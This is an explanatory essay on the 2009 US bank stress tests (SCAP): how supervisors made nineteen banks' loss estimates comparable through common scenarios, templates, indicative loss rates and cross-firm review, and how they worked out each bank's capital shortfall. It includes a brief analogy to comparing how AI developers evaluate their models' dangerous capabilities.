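# The 2009 US bank stress tests and what they offer for comparing AI developers

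## Why nobody could compare the banks' losses in early 2009

US bank supervisors ran the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), which newspapers called the bank stress test, from February to May 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. It covered the nineteen largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups ("banks" for short). Supervisors had each bank estimate what it would lose over two years if the recession turned out deeper than forecasters expected. They corrected the estimates and then published how much more capital each bank needed. The nineteen banks held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system and more than half of the loans, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the design paper that the Federal Reserve released during the test. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Troubled Asset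 Relief Program* (2010) that the test had largely met its goals, including stronger confidence in the banks, though economists disagree about how much credit the test deserves.

Before the test, investors knew that American banks faced very large losses but not which banks would bear them. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a speech given four days after the results came out, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that the trouble came both from high expected losses and from the unusually wide range of uncertainty around them. If a bank's plausible losses range from an amount it can easily absorb to one that would ruin it, a cautious lender will refuse to lend to it even if the smaller loss is more likely.

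### How a loss reaches a bank's capital

A bank borrows most of the money it lends, mainly from depositors and bondholders. The rest is its capital, which comes from shareholders and does not have to be repaid on any fixed date. Common equity, the part that belongs to ordinary shareholders, consists of the money they paid in plus the profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses first. Preferred shareholders receive a set dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything, and they usually cannot vote. A bank also keeps a loan-loss reserve, an amount it has already subtracted from the value of its loans because some borrowers will probably default.

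In a bad year, a hypothetical bank's borrowers default on $6 billion of loans and the bank recovers none of the money, while the rest of its business earns $1 billion.

| $ billions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 20 | 21 |
| Loans at face value | 82 | 76 |
| Loan-loss reserve | −2 | 0 |
| Total assets | 100 | 97 |
| Deposits and other debts | 92 | 92 |
| Preferred stock | 3 | 3 |
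| Common equity | 5 | 2 |
| Tier 1 capital ratio | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Tier 1 common capital ratio | 6.3% | 2.6% |

The reserve absorbs $2 billion of the loss and the year's earnings absorb another $1 billion. The remaining $3 billion comes out of common equity. Depositors and preferred shareholders lose nothing. But the reserve is now empty, and every dollar the bank sets aside to refill it will reduce common equity further.

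The last two rows are capital ratios. Supervisors divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets, such as business loans, count for more than much safer ones, such as government bonds. Here the bonds and cash count for nothing and the loans count in full, so the total is $80 billion before the loss and $76 billion after it. Tier 1 capital is the core capital that absorbs losses. It includes common equity and some preferred stock, minus items such as goodwill that would be worth little in a failure. Tier 1 common capital is the common-equity part alone.

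Bernanke explained that American rules of the time treated a bank as "well capitalized" if its Tier 1 capital came to 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The invented bank still passes, although it has lost three-fifths of its common equity. Real banks were in a similar position. Official figures reproduced by Ross, Rhee and Metrick in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises* show that Bank of America ended 2008 with Tier 1 capital of $173.2 billion, or 10.6 percent of risk-weighted assets, but only $74.5 billion of that, or 4.6 percent, was common equity. All nineteen banks exceeded their regulatory minimums that December. Investors could therefore learn little from the minimums, and they had begun to look at the kind of capital a bank held as well as the amount.

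### Why outsiders could not rank the banks

At most of the nineteen banks, most of the assets were loans that the bank carried at cost minus a reserve for losses. A bank lowered the value of such a loan when repayment became doubtful, but not when the market price of similar loans fell. The Federal Reserve defended this practice by arguing that banks fund themselves largely with stable deposits and intend to hold their loans until borrowers repay, so a low price in a market with few buyers need not mean a loss. That argument is reasonable, but the practice makes a loan's value on the books depend on the bank's own judgement of when repayment is doubtful.

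Before its bad year, the invented bank's books show loans worth $80 billion and Tier 1 capital of $8 billion. If investors are paying only 90 percent of book value for loans like these, an analyst who reprices the whole portfolio finds an $8 billion loss and no capital left. The bank, which carries the same loans at book value, still considers itself solvent.

Published loss estimates differed in other ways too. Bernanke noted that some studies counted losses from the start of the crisis in mid-2007, while others projected losses over the whole remaining life of the loans. Some covered the entire banking system, not just the largest firms. Some may also have counted losses twice. When one bank bought another in 2008, it marked down the troubled loans it acquired, and an analyst who missed the markdown would expect the same loss again. These markdowns totaled almost $65 billion across the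 nineteen banks.

Estimates of bank losses in the spring of 2009 were hard to compare because they measured different things. The International Monetary Fund's figures implied that US banks would lose about 8 percent of their loans in a stressed scenario, counted over the whole lifetime of the loans. A large rating agency's figure was about 4¾ percent a year for two years, or about 9½ percent in total. Even official figures for losses already taken could look inconsistent. Bernanke put them at about $325 billion for the nineteen banks, and the Federal Reserve's design paper put them at about $400 billion. The design paper's total included $65 billion of markdowns on assets the banks had bought from failed or distressed firms, which is close to the gap between the two figures.

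The government's own early projections had the same weakness. Tim Clark, who worked on bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, and Matthew Kabaker and Lee Sachs, who advised Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, describe them in *Bank Capital, Phase 2* (2018). In late 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York privately projected a capital deficit of as much as $290 billion under stress and up to $684 billion in an extreme case. A footnote adds that these were rough estimates of gross losses and did not properly account for earnings or taxes. As the invented bank shows, a $6 billion loss can leave a capital shortfall of only $3 billion, so a reader who mistakes the loss for the shortfall can overstate it by a factor of two.

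With better disclosure, outsiders might have been able to compare the banks' losses themselves. Banks filed a standard quarterly report with the Federal Reserve, but its categories were broad, and beyond it each bank had much freedom in how it broke down its loans for investors. To forecast mortgage losses, an analyst needs to know how much borrowers owed relative to the value of their houses, their credit scores and the year they borrowed. Even supervisors had to request those details from each bank in a standard format once the test began. The nineteen companies also ran different businesses. They included the insurer MetLife, the credit-card company American Express, the car lender GMAC and the former investment bank Goldman Sachs alongside ordinary lenders, so a single loss rate for "loans" would have meant something different at each.

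### Three agencies, each with part of the picture

Supervisors could see private information that investors could not, but four agencies divided the work, which made it difficult to compare banks. The Federal Reserve supervised each group's parent holding company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervised national banks, the subsidiaries that operate under a federal charter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits, wound up failed banks, and supervised state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised savings institutions. At Citigroup, for instance, the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company, the OCC supervised Citibank, and the FDIC insured Citibank's deposits.

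Regulators' examinations were also little use for comparing banks. Bernanke said that an examination typically covered one business line or one type of asset at a single firm. Examiners could learn a great deal about one bank's credit cards without producing a loss figure that could be compared with another bank's. Clark and colleagues describe the 2009 test as the first time that regulators had analysed potential losses across the banking system on a like-for-like basis, so before then no agency had comparable figures.

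The banks' internal stress tests had not solved this problem either. According to the GAO's March 2009 review, *Financial Regulation*, regulators had found numerous weaknesses in these tests at several large institutions before the crisis. The limited review found no case in which a regulator had taken aggressive steps because of those weaknesses. The regulators explained that the firms had looked financially strong and that managers had shown them plans for improvement.

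### The choices open in February 2009

In October 2008 the Treasury offered banks up to $250 billion through the Capital Purchase Program, part of the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) that Congress had approved that month. The Treasury bought non-voting preferred stock worth 1 to 3 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, according to Mondaq's *The TARP Capital Purchase Program* (2008). By late February 2009 some 400 banks had already received about $200 billion, American Banker reported in *Treasury Details Terms for New Cash Infusion into Banks*.

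Clark and colleagues credit the injections with helping to stop the panic of that autumn, but using preferred stock weakened their effect. The dividend rose after five years and the money came with limits on executive pay, so investors expected banks to repay it as soon as they could and came to regard it as a loan. In the invented bank, $3 billion of new preferred stock would raise the Tier 1 ratio but leave common equity unchanged.

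Barack Obama took office in January with the economy shrinking at an annual rate of 8 percent. His advisers were weighing several options, including relaxing the rules and letting banks earn their way back to health over some years. Obama ruled that out, saying "Do Sweden, not Japan". Sweden's government had handled its banking crisis quickly, while Japan's had been slow.

Officials could also buy or guarantee the banks' bad assets, but it was hard to set a price. If the government pays the invented bank $80 billion for loans that would fetch $72 billion in the market, it gives the owners a hidden subsidy of $8 billion. If it offers $72 billion, the sale would wipe out the bank's capital, so the bank refuses. Officials had already promised to guarantee $306 billion of assets at Citigroup and $118 billion at Bank of America, and they struggled to find fair prices for thousands of securities.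 The guarantee for Bank of America never took effect.

Nationalisation was the most contentious option. The government would take control of the weakest banks, or force their creditors to turn debt into shares, as the FDIC routinely did with small failed banks. Supporters thought it fair that those who had financed reckless lending should pay for it. Clark and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting nationalisation: the government had no legal procedure for winding up a large holding company, it had a poor record as an owner of businesses, and losses for one bank's creditors might cause other banks' creditors to run. They are defending a decision they took part in, so their account is not neutral. But they concede that some people on Obama's team had talked about nationalising banks during the transition, and that the rumours drove bank shares down further, since investors did not want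 to buy shares that the government might soon wipe out.

The team wanted private investors to supply most of the capital. In his speech of 10 February, *Secretary Geithner Introduces Financial Stability Plan*, Geithner (2009) announced a "comprehensive stress test" on which the major banks' regulators would work together. Banks that needed capital could get government money as a bridge to private money. He also promised a public-private fund to buy bad assets, starting at $500 billion and perhaps growing to $1 trillion, and schemes for consumer lending and housing.

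Investors reacted badly to the speech. The Dow Jones index was down about 70 points before Geithner began, and it fell by about 200 during the half-hour he spoke, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Stocks fall as government unveils financial plan*. It closed 4.6 percent lower. Bank shares lost 14 percent on average, The Washington Times (2009) reported. The timing strongly suggests that the speech caused the fall, but investors were not necessarily reacting to the stress test, which was one item among many. Both papers reported complaints about a lack of detail, above all about what the government would do with the bad assets.

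### The launch and the Capital Assistance Program

Officials gave more details two weeks later. On 23 February the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the other banking agencies promised in a joint statement that the government would ensure banks had the capital they needed, and stated a "strong presumption" that banks should stay in private hands (Federal Reserve, 2009). On 25 February the agencies launched the test for every US bank holding company with assets above $100 billion and promised to finish by the end of April (Federal Reserve, *Agencies to Begin Forward-Looking Economic Assessments*, 2009).

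On the same day, the U.S. Treasury published the terms of the Capital Assistance Program, which would provide public capital to banks. A bank that the test found short of capital would commit to sell the Treasury enough of a new kind of preferred stock to cover the shortfall. According to the OCC's *FAQs* for the exercise, the bank then had six months to raise private capital instead, and could cancel the commitment without penalty if it succeeded. Smaller banks could also apply for the money without taking the test.

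The new stock paid a 9 percent dividend and, unlike the preferred stock of 2008, could become common equity. The bank could convert it at any time with its regulator's approval, and any that remained after seven years would convert automatically. With approval, a bank could also swap its 2008 preferred stock for the new kind. If the invented bank made this swap after its bad year and then converted all $3 billion, its common equity would rise from $2 billion to $5 billion without any new money. Clark and colleagues estimate that allowing these swaps added about $200 billion to what the government could do with its limited funds.

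The conversion price was 90 percent of the bank's average share price over the twenty trading days to 9 February, the day before Geithner's speech, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2009). If that average was $10, the Treasury would receive shares at $9 each even if they had since dropped to $5. The taxpayer would then bear much of the fall, and existing shareholders would keep more of the bank than if the Treasury had paid the market price. If the shares recovered to $12, the bank would do better to sell to private investors. Recipients also had to accept limits on executive pay, dividends, share buybacks and cash acquisitions, and to report monthly on their lending.

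Officials announced the money before the results because a test that exposed a weak bank and left it to find capital alone could have started the run they feared. Investors were also likely to assume the worst while they waited weeks for the results. The Treasury had now committed to covering capital shortfalls of unknown size, and the supervisors had about two months to measure them.

People concerned with AI look at this case because outsiders have similar trouble comparing the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Each company tests its own models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, mostly with tests and tools it chooses itself, and it keeps private much of what an outsider would need to check the results. When two companies report different results, the models may differ, or only the tests may. The results also lack a common unit, whereas the banks all reported their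 losses in dollars.

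## How supervisors made nineteen sets of estimates comparable, February to April 2009

In February 2009 nobody knew whether the banks' future losses would be manageable. Clark (2019), in *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview*, recalled outside estimates ranging from a few hundred billion dollars to two trillion. Losses at the low end would hardly have been a problem, but at the high end they could have wiped out the whole banking system's capital.

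The supervisors gave all nineteen banks the same assumptions about the economy and the same form for their estimates, which the banks sent back in early March. Teams from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC then questioned and corrected those estimates for several weeks, and in late April they told each bank how much capital it provisionally needed. The Federal Reserve explained the method in its design paper of 24 April, about two weeks before it published the results.

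### Coverage and starting point

The threshold for taking part, $100 billion of assets at the end of 2008, was easy to apply and brought in several newcomers. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, American Express and GMAC had become bank holding companies only between September and December 2008, so a test held earlier in the crisis would have missed them. Hirtle, Schuermann and Stiroh, all then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, make this point in *Macroprudential Supervision of Financial Institutions* (2009), the fullest early account of the method. They also think the threshold was too narrow, because a smaller firm can matter a great deal if it settles payments for other banks or dominates one market. Adding such firms would also have given some of the nineteen more peers for comparison.

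All the banks started from their balance sheets of 31 December 2008, as reported to the Federal Reserve, adjusted for any significant merger or sale since then. They projected losses for 2009 and 2010, and had to end 2010 with enough reserves to cover the losses they expected in 2011. A longer horizon would have caught more of the bad mortgages of 2006 and 2007, but forecasts for later years would have been less reliable. A loan loss meant money that borrowers would fail to repay, not a fall in the loan's market price. These rules removed two of the main reasons outside estimates had been so hard to compare.

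The supervisors also held each bank's balance sheet fixed. According to the GAO, they gave banks no credit for new lending and generally none for future cost cuts. Bank officials objected that their new loans were generally safer than their old ones because they had tightened their lending standards, and some said their banks would probably cut costs in a deep recession, partly by laying off staff. Both objections are fair, and the rule probably made the estimates harsher than necessary. But it stopped banks from improving their results by promising to behave differently, and supervisors had no common way to check such promises.

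The supervisors made an exception for one future change. Banks had moved many loans off their balance sheets into separate legal entities, and new accounting rules were likely to return roughly $900 billion of these assets in January 2010. Some agency staff argued against counting them early, but the supervisors did so, raising the banks' risk-weighted assets by about $700 billion. A bank that had used these entities heavily therefore no longer looked safer than one that had kept its loans on its own books.

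### The two scenarios

The banks estimated everything twice, once for each of two possible paths of the American economy.

| | Baseline 2009 | Baseline 2010 | More adverse 2009 | More adverse 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in real GDP | −2.0% | +2.1% | −3.3% | +0.5% |
| Average unemployment rate | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The baseline for growth and unemployment was the average of three February surveys of professional forecasters. For house prices, supervisors relied mainly on futures contracts tied to an index of prices in ten cities. A house worth $100,000 at the end of 2008 would be worth about $83,000 two years later in the baseline and about $73,000 in the more adverse scenario.

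The Federal Reserve gave rough odds for the more adverse scenario. Based on forecasters' errors since the late 1970s, it saw about a 10 percent chance that unemployment would average 10.3 percent or more in 2010. Forecasters' own odds in early 2009 implied about a 15 percent chance that growth would be as weak and unemployment as high as in the scenario. The Federal Reserve used the record of house prices since 1900 to put the chance of prices ending 10 percent below the baseline at roughly one in ten. The supervisors wanted conditions that were "severe but plausible" and did not present the scenario as the worst that could happen.

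The economy worsened while the teams worked. By late April forecasters expected unemployment to average 9.3 percent in 2010, half a point more than in the baseline, and many observers thought the scenario too mild. That was a serious criticism of the test as a measure of safety, but it mattered less for comparing banks, because all nineteen estimates assumed the same recession even if they were all too low.

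The scenarios specified only three variables, which Hirtle and colleagues say was deliberate. A recession hurts a credit-card company mainly through unemployment and a mortgage lender mainly through house prices, often in a few cities. Supervisors therefore asked each bank to work out which factors mattered most for its business. But banks made different assumptions about whatever the scenarios left open, including interest rates and share prices, and the teams later corrected only some of these differences. Later American tests specified more than two dozen variables, according to Hirtle (2018), in *Structural and cyclical macroprudential objectives in supervisory stress testing*.

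### The template

Each bank filled in the common three-part template once for each scenario. In the first part, it listed its loans in twelve categories, with the balance at the end of 2008 and the losses it expected in 2009 and 2010 for each. Most of the categories came from reports that banks already filed with regulators, so supervisors could check the balances against earlier filings. Other rows covered bonds and other securities, trading positions, and unused lending commitments that customers might draw on in a recession.

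The second part covered the resources a bank could use to absorb losses. The main one was pre-provision net revenue, which is interest and fee income minus running costs, before the bank sets money aside for bad loans. The bank also entered its loan-loss reserve at the start and end of each year. In the third part, it projected its Tier 1 capital, common equity and risk-weighted assets. The invented bank from the earlier example would enter its $6 billion of loan losses in the first part, its $1 billion of earnings and the $2 billion drawn from its reserve in the second, and its remaining capital in the third.

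Any fixed form will miss something at a company with unusual business, so a note on the template required banks to add an estimate for any position, business or risk that would materially affect losses but was not covered by the form. Supervisors also encouraged banks to submit figures in finer categories if their own calculations used them, and asked for the methods and assumptions behind every projection.

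Many banks struggled to fill in the form. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in *Lessons from the Crisis Stress Tests* (2010) that many could not quickly and consistently add up their exposures across products, business lines, subsidiaries and countries. Bank officials told the GAO that the requests were mostly clear but that gathering the data was among their hardest and slowest tasks. A better template could not have fixed this within a few weeks, because the problem was in the banks' own records.

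### The indicative loss rates

Two careful banks can assume the same recession, with 10.3 percent unemployment, and still estimate different losses because they disagree about how many cardholders will default. To narrow such differences, the supervisors gave every bank a range of expected losses for each type of loan, called indicative loss rates. The Federal Reserve's results paper of 7 May lists these rates as the share of the loan balance that a bank would lose over two years.

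| Type of loan | Baseline (%) | More adverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages, prime | 1.5–2.5 | 3–4 |
| First mortgages, Alt-A | 7.5–9.5 | 9.5–13 |
| First mortgages, subprime | 15–20 | 21–28 |
| Second mortgages, fixed sum | 18–20 | 22–25 |
| Home-equity credit lines | 6–8 | 8–11 |
| Loans to businesses | 3–4 | 5–8 |
| Construction | 8–12 | 15–18 |
| Apartment buildings | 3.5–6.5 | 10–11 |
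| Other commercial property | 4–5 | 7–9 |
| Credit cards | 12–17 | 18–20 |
| Other consumer loans | 4–6 | 8–12 |
| Other loans | 2–4 | 4–10 |

Subprime borrowers had poor credit records, and Alt-A borrowers fell between prime and subprime, often because they had not fully documented their income. In the more adverse scenario, $10 billion of prime mortgages would lose $300 million to $400 million, while the same amount of subprime mortgages would lose $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion. A template with a single row for mortgages would have hidden most of the difference between a cautious lender and a reckless one.

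The agencies derived the ranges partly from past losses at large banks and partly from statistical models that linked losses to unemployment and house prices. Past losses were a poor guide for home mortgages because house prices had not fallen that far in recent decades, so the agencies relied more on models built from individual loan records. They also studied the mortgages held by failing banks.

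A bank needed strong evidence to report a loss rate outside the range, especially one below the minimum. Similarly, a bank that expected to earn much more in the more adverse scenario than it had in 2008 had to show why. Both rules put the burden of proof on the optimistic bank. That made sense when every bank had a reason to understate its losses, but a bank whose customers really were safer had to do more work than its rivals.

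Some bankers thought the ranges had too much influence and told the GAO that the Federal Reserve had made substantial efforts to keep results in line with the indicative rates, although it used a bank's own information where it judged that information reliable. The ranges do not seem to have fully determined the results. In the more adverse scenario, the average loss rate across the banks was 22.5 percent for credit cards, above the top of the range, and 8.5 percent for commercial property, below the combined range of 9 to 12 percent. The complaint may still be right in some cases, because averages can hide pressure on individual banks.

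Nearly all the bankers the GAO interviewed agreed that the loss rates affected the test's severity more than the scenario did. Some thought the rates fit a worse recession than the one in the scenario. Clark, one of the test's main designers, later said much the same, and thought the harsh rates had helped the test's credibility when the scenario began to look mild.

### Joint teams, each covering one subject at every bank

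More than 150 people from the agencies, including examiners, economists, lawyers, accountants and financial analysts, reviewed the banks' submissions. The agencies used cross-firm review, dividing most of these people into teams that each examined one subject at every bank. One team examined consumer loans, and others examined business and property loans, securities, trading positions, revenue or reserves.

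Each large bank had examiners who worked on its premises all year and knew its managers, systems and past mistakes, and the subject teams drew on their knowledge. Specialists in accounting, capital rules and economic modelling also advised all the teams. To keep the banks informed, supervisors held conference calls three times a week and circulated answers to common questions.

According to the GAO, one group of economists and supervisors wrote the scenarios and helped estimate the loss rates. The subject teams then collected and checked the banks' figures, and a third group combined the evidence and worked out each bank's capital need. The Federal Reserve led the discussions, but the OCC and the FDIC had members in every group, and the OCC lent some of its own models for estimating losses. The Treasury was funding the backstop of public capital it had promised in February, but a Treasury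 official told the GAO that the department had generally stayed out of designing and running the test.

The agencies set up a voting system for disputes but usually settled them by consensus. One dispute arose on 9 April, when the board that writes American accounting standards eased its rules on when a bank must recognise a fall in the value of its securities. Some staff wanted to use the new rules in both scenarios because they thought this gave a better picture of what banks would actually lose. Others argued that a bank in a deep recession might have to sell its securities at distressed prices. The supervisors applied the new rules in the baseline scenario and kept the stricter treatment in the more adverse one. They did this for all nineteen banks, whereas separate teams examining each bank might have made different choices.

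### How supervisors built their own estimates

The indicative loss rates were for the industry as a whole. To judge a particular bank, the teams needed a supervisory benchmark, an estimate they made by applying the same method to each bank's own data.

For mortgages, the banks supplied the type of loan, the location and how well the borrower had documented their income. They also supplied the credit scores, loan sizes relative to house values and years the loans were made, which outside analysts had lacked. Most of these features proved to be strong predictors of default. The team first made the banks' assumptions about early repayment and new lending roughly comparable. It then estimated losses on each bank's portfolio using the same methods, which it had fitted to data from the whole industry. When a bank's estimate did not match the loans it held, the team adjusted the estimate.

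Business loans needed a different approach, since a bank may lend to thousands of very different companies. Banks already graded their business borrowers, but one bank's grade 4 might be another's grade 5. The banks or the supervisors therefore matched each grade to a probability of default, and the team checked the result against risk measures from outside vendors. Because a group of borrowers with a 4 percent chance of default may actually default at a rate of 2 percent or 7 percent, the team then ran a simulation that varied the default rates many times and recorded the loss each time. This produced a range of possible losses for each bank, calculated in the same way for all of them.

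One danger in commercial property was that borrowers would be unable to refinance loans that fell due in 2009 or 2010. Suppose a developer owes $90 million on a building now worth $100 million, and new lenders will lend only 70 percent of a building's value. The developer must find $20 million or default. For each loan, the team's model calculated the ratio of the debt to the building's current value and compared it with a benchmark like the 70 percent in this example. For loans that fell due later, the team used commercial models that accounted for rents and local markets.

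The banks also held about $1.5 trillion of securities. More than half were government bonds and other debt with little or no credit risk, so the team concentrated on the rest. It examined more than 100,000 individual securities. Many were claims on pools of mortgages or other loans, with some protection because other investors took the first losses. If the team expected a pool's losses to exceed that protection, it marked the security down to its market value. For example, a security protected against losses of up to 10 percent failed this check if the team expected the pool to lose 14 percent. The team used loss rates for the underlying loans consistent with those for loans that banks held directly, so a bank could not make the same kind of mortgage look safer by holding it as a security. The team treated securities more harshly in one respect, because it counted a fall in market price once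 a security had failed the check.

Revenue was harder to model than losses. The team compared each bank's projections with its past results, with those of similar banks, and with the internal reports that its managers used to plan the business. A bank that gave supervisors a rosier forecast than it used internally was likely to face questions. Supervisors used their own revenue estimate when it was lower than the bank's. The Federal Reserve stated no matching rule for when it was higher, so this correction was designed to catch optimistic forecasts.

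Banks had acquired some loans at a discount in takeovers. To avoid counting the same losses twice, the teams estimated losses on the full amount that borrowers owed and then subtracted the discount. If a bank had paid $7 billion for loans with a face value of $10 billion and the team expected borrowers to default on $2.5 billion, the $3 billion discount already covered the loss. The discounts came to more than $90 billion, but only about $64 billion reduced losses in the more adverse scenario. Part of the rest covered losses that would come after 2010.

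### A credit-card estimate, corrected

Two hypothetical banks, A and B, each have $40 billion of credit-card loans at the end of 2008. For the more adverse scenario, Bank A estimates losses of $8 billion, or 20 percent. Bank B estimates $6.3 billion, or just under 16 percent. Bank B's rate is below the indicative range of 18 to 20 percent, so it has to justify its estimate.

Bank B's documents show that it expects to close many accounts, so it applied its loss rate of 17.5 percent to an average balance of only $36 billion. Bank A assumed that its balance would stay at $40 billion. When the team applies Bank A's assumption to both banks, Bank B's loss rises to $7 billion.

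The team then runs both portfolios through the same model, using customers' credit scores, how fast they repay, how much of their credit limits they have used and where they live. For Bank A, the model gives 20 percent, the same as the bank's own figure. For Bank B, whose customers have better scores, it gives 18.5 percent, or $7.4 billion. Bank B defends its lower rate with evidence from years when unemployment was low, but the team does not accept this and raises the bank's figure to match the model's.

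| Credit-card losses, $ billions | Bank A | Bank B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 8.0 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| With the same assumption about balances | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| After the correction | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 |

Bank B's customers are safer, but that explains only $0.6 billion of the original gap. Another $0.7 billion came from the different assumption about balances and $0.4 billion from Bank B's optimism. If the team had moved Bank B to the middle of the indicative range, it would have estimated Bank B's loss at $7.6 billion and understated the real difference between the two banks.

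The corrections to credit-card losses seem to have been fairly small. According to the design paper, the supervisors' results were generally close to the banks' own once the team had made the assumptions consistent. The Federal Reserve did not publish the banks' original figures alongside the corrected ones, so outsiders could not see how much the review had changed each bank's figures.

### What comparing the banks side by side added

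Before the crisis, supervisors mostly assessed whether each bank was sound on its own. Hirtle and colleagues argue that this can miss a danger to the system, because banks that each look strong may all be exposed to the same shock. They cite the economist Charles Goodhart, who thought that Japan's banks in the 1990s were strong individually but weak as a group when property prices fell. Supervisors had sometimes examined several banks at once before 2009, but usually only in one line of business. The new test covered nearly the whole of every firm at the same time.

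The authors think the test benefited greatly from three separate estimates of losses. Economists at the agencies estimated losses for the whole industry, the subject teams estimated them from each bank's detailed data, and the banks produced their own figures. Supervisors could add up the nineteen banks' estimates and see whether the total was plausible for the industry. If every bank assumed that it would do slightly better than average, the total would look too low, even if each estimate seemed reasonable on its own. The authors also cite a general statistical finding that an average of several forecasts usually does better than any one of them, particularly when the economy has just changed in a way that past data do not reflect.

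Supervisors could also argue with the banks from a stronger position because they had their own figures. An examiner who has only the bank's model can question its assumptions but cannot easily offer a better number. The teams could compare a bank with others like it, because the nineteen included several big card lenders, regional banks and firms with large trading businesses. Tarullo said that examining all the banks at the same time had made outliers easier to spot.

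These views come from people inside the Federal Reserve, none of whom could compare the test with a bank-by-bank review of the same firms in the same months. Their explanation is still convincing because it describes a specific advantage. A forecast that customers will repay their loans early may look sensible to a team that sees only one bank, but it will stand out if the other eighteen banks expect the opposite. Greg Feldberg, who covered several of the banks as a Federal Reserve analyst, later told Congress that the test had been "a revelation and a revolution" (Feldberg (2024), in *Stress Testing*), but he put more weight on another change, which was that supervisors now looked ahead at possible losses as well as checking current balance sheets.

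### What the supervisors did not standardise

The final estimates depended heavily on judgement. The supervisors had no fixed formula for combining a bank's figure, their own benchmarks and what the resident examiners knew. Tarullo defended this, saying it was important "not to become a slave to any one model". He had good reason to be wary of models in 2009, and Hirtle has since called the supervisors' models of the time "somewhat primitive". But judgement made the results hard for outsiders to check. Some bankers complained to the GAO that they had to document every assumption while the Federal Reserve did not fully explain how it estimated losses. They said this made it harder to supply the right evidence.

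The banks also used their own models for their first estimates. The teams examined these models and corrected the results, but did not make the banks replace the models. Since the final figures drew on both the banks' estimates and the supervisors', they probably still reflected some of the differences between models.

A common scenario can also be harder on some banks than on others. A deep fall in house prices tests a mortgage lender much more severely than a firm that mainly looks after other investors' securities. The test also included no separate estimate of losses from fraud or failed computer systems, or of what would happen if lenders suddenly refused to renew a bank's funding, although the banks did have to consider funding costs when they projected their income. Hirtle and colleagues explain that these risks are harder to express as a single loss figure.

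The largest gap was in trading. Only banks with at least $100 billion of trading assets had to estimate trading losses, which meant Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley. These five calculated what their positions on 20 February 2009 would lose if market prices instantly moved as much as they had between the end of June and the end of December 2008, a period that included the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Supervisors made their own calculations from the banks' internal risk reports and investigated large differences. The five banks also estimated what they would lose if the firms on the other side of their trades defaulted, but the quality of those estimates varied, and supervisors sometimes had to make their own. The other fourteen banks faced no market shock, so a bank with $90 billion of trading assets would have reported no trading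 losses from one.

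## From estimated losses to a published shortfall for each bank, April and May 2009

By late April 2009 the supervisors had estimated each bank's losses and revenue in the more adverse scenario. They still had to turn those estimates into a single number for each bank, the extra common equity it would have to hold.

### The formula and the two thresholds

Supervisors began with a bank's capital at the end of 2008 and worked out how much would be left at the end of 2010:

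capital in 2010 = capital in 2008 − losses + discounts on acquired loans + revenue and reserves + tax relief − preferred dividends

Revenue is again net of running costs. If a bank could safely reduce its loan-loss reserve by the end of 2010, supervisors added the amount released. Most banks instead needed a bigger reserve to cover 2011 losses, so supervisors subtracted the increase. They assumed that ordinary shareholders would receive no dividends.

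A loss reduces a company's tax bill. Supervisors used an average tax rate of 35 percent, so a bank that lost $10 billion before tax would lose $6.5 billion after it. The other $3.5 billion becomes a deferred tax asset, which lets the bank pay less tax in later years. This asset has value only if the bank earns profits again, so capital rules limited how much of it a bank could count toward its capital. The banks with the heaviest losses could therefore get less relief than the 35 percent rate implies.

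Supervisors divided the remaining capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, including the assets that new accounting rules were about to return to its balance sheet. A bank needed a capital buffer if its Tier 1 capital would fall below 6 percent or its Tier 1 common capital below 4 percent. Six percent was already the threshold for a "well capitalized" bank. Existing rules set no figure for common equity and required only in general terms that it make up most of Tier 1 capital. Bernanke conceded that no single measure of capital would guarantee a return of confidence. He stressed that the two thresholds were not a new permanent standard and that the exercise was not a test of solvency.

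The invented bank from the earlier example ended its bad year with Tier 1 capital of 6.6 percent and common equity of 2.6 percent, so it passes the first threshold and fails the second. It has $2 billion of common equity and needs about $3 billion to reach 4 percent of its $76 billion of risk-weighted assets. It could close the gap by converting $1 billion of its preferred stock into common shares, without raising new money.

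Many analysts had expected a stricter measure, tangible common equity, which takes account of unrealised losses. Gerard Cassidy of RBC Capital Markets calculated that it would have added more than $68 billion to the banks' combined shortfall (Enrich, Fitzpatrick and Eckblad, 2009, *Banks Won Concessions on Stress Tests*, Wall Street Journal). That would have nearly doubled the final figure of $75 billion.

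### Why the need was $185 billion

The Federal Reserve's results paper of 7 May contains enough figures to work through most of the formula for each bank and for all of them together. This section shows Bank of America's figures beside the totals.

| $ billions, more adverse scenario | All nineteen banks | Bank of America |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 common capital, end of 2008 | 412.5 | 74.5 |
| Losses, 2009 and 2010 | −599.2 | −136.6 |
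| Discounts already taken on acquired loans | +64.3 | +13.3 |
| Revenue and reserves | +362.9 | +74.5 |
| Left before tax and preferred dividends | 240.5 | 25.7 |
| Risk-weighted assets, end of 2008 | 7,814.8 | 1,633.8 |
| Tier 1 common capital ratio | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Capital needed to reach 4 percent | 312.6 | 65.4 |
| Gap | 72.1 | 39.7 |
| Need published by the supervisors, as of end of 2008 | 185.0 | 46.5 |

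The banks would lose an estimated 9.1 percent of their loans in two years, more than the 1930s peak of 8.75 percent for American commercial banks in the series that the GAO used. Home mortgages and other consumer loans accounted for $322 billion, about 70 percent of the loan losses. The five firms with large trading businesses would have another $99 billion in trading losses.

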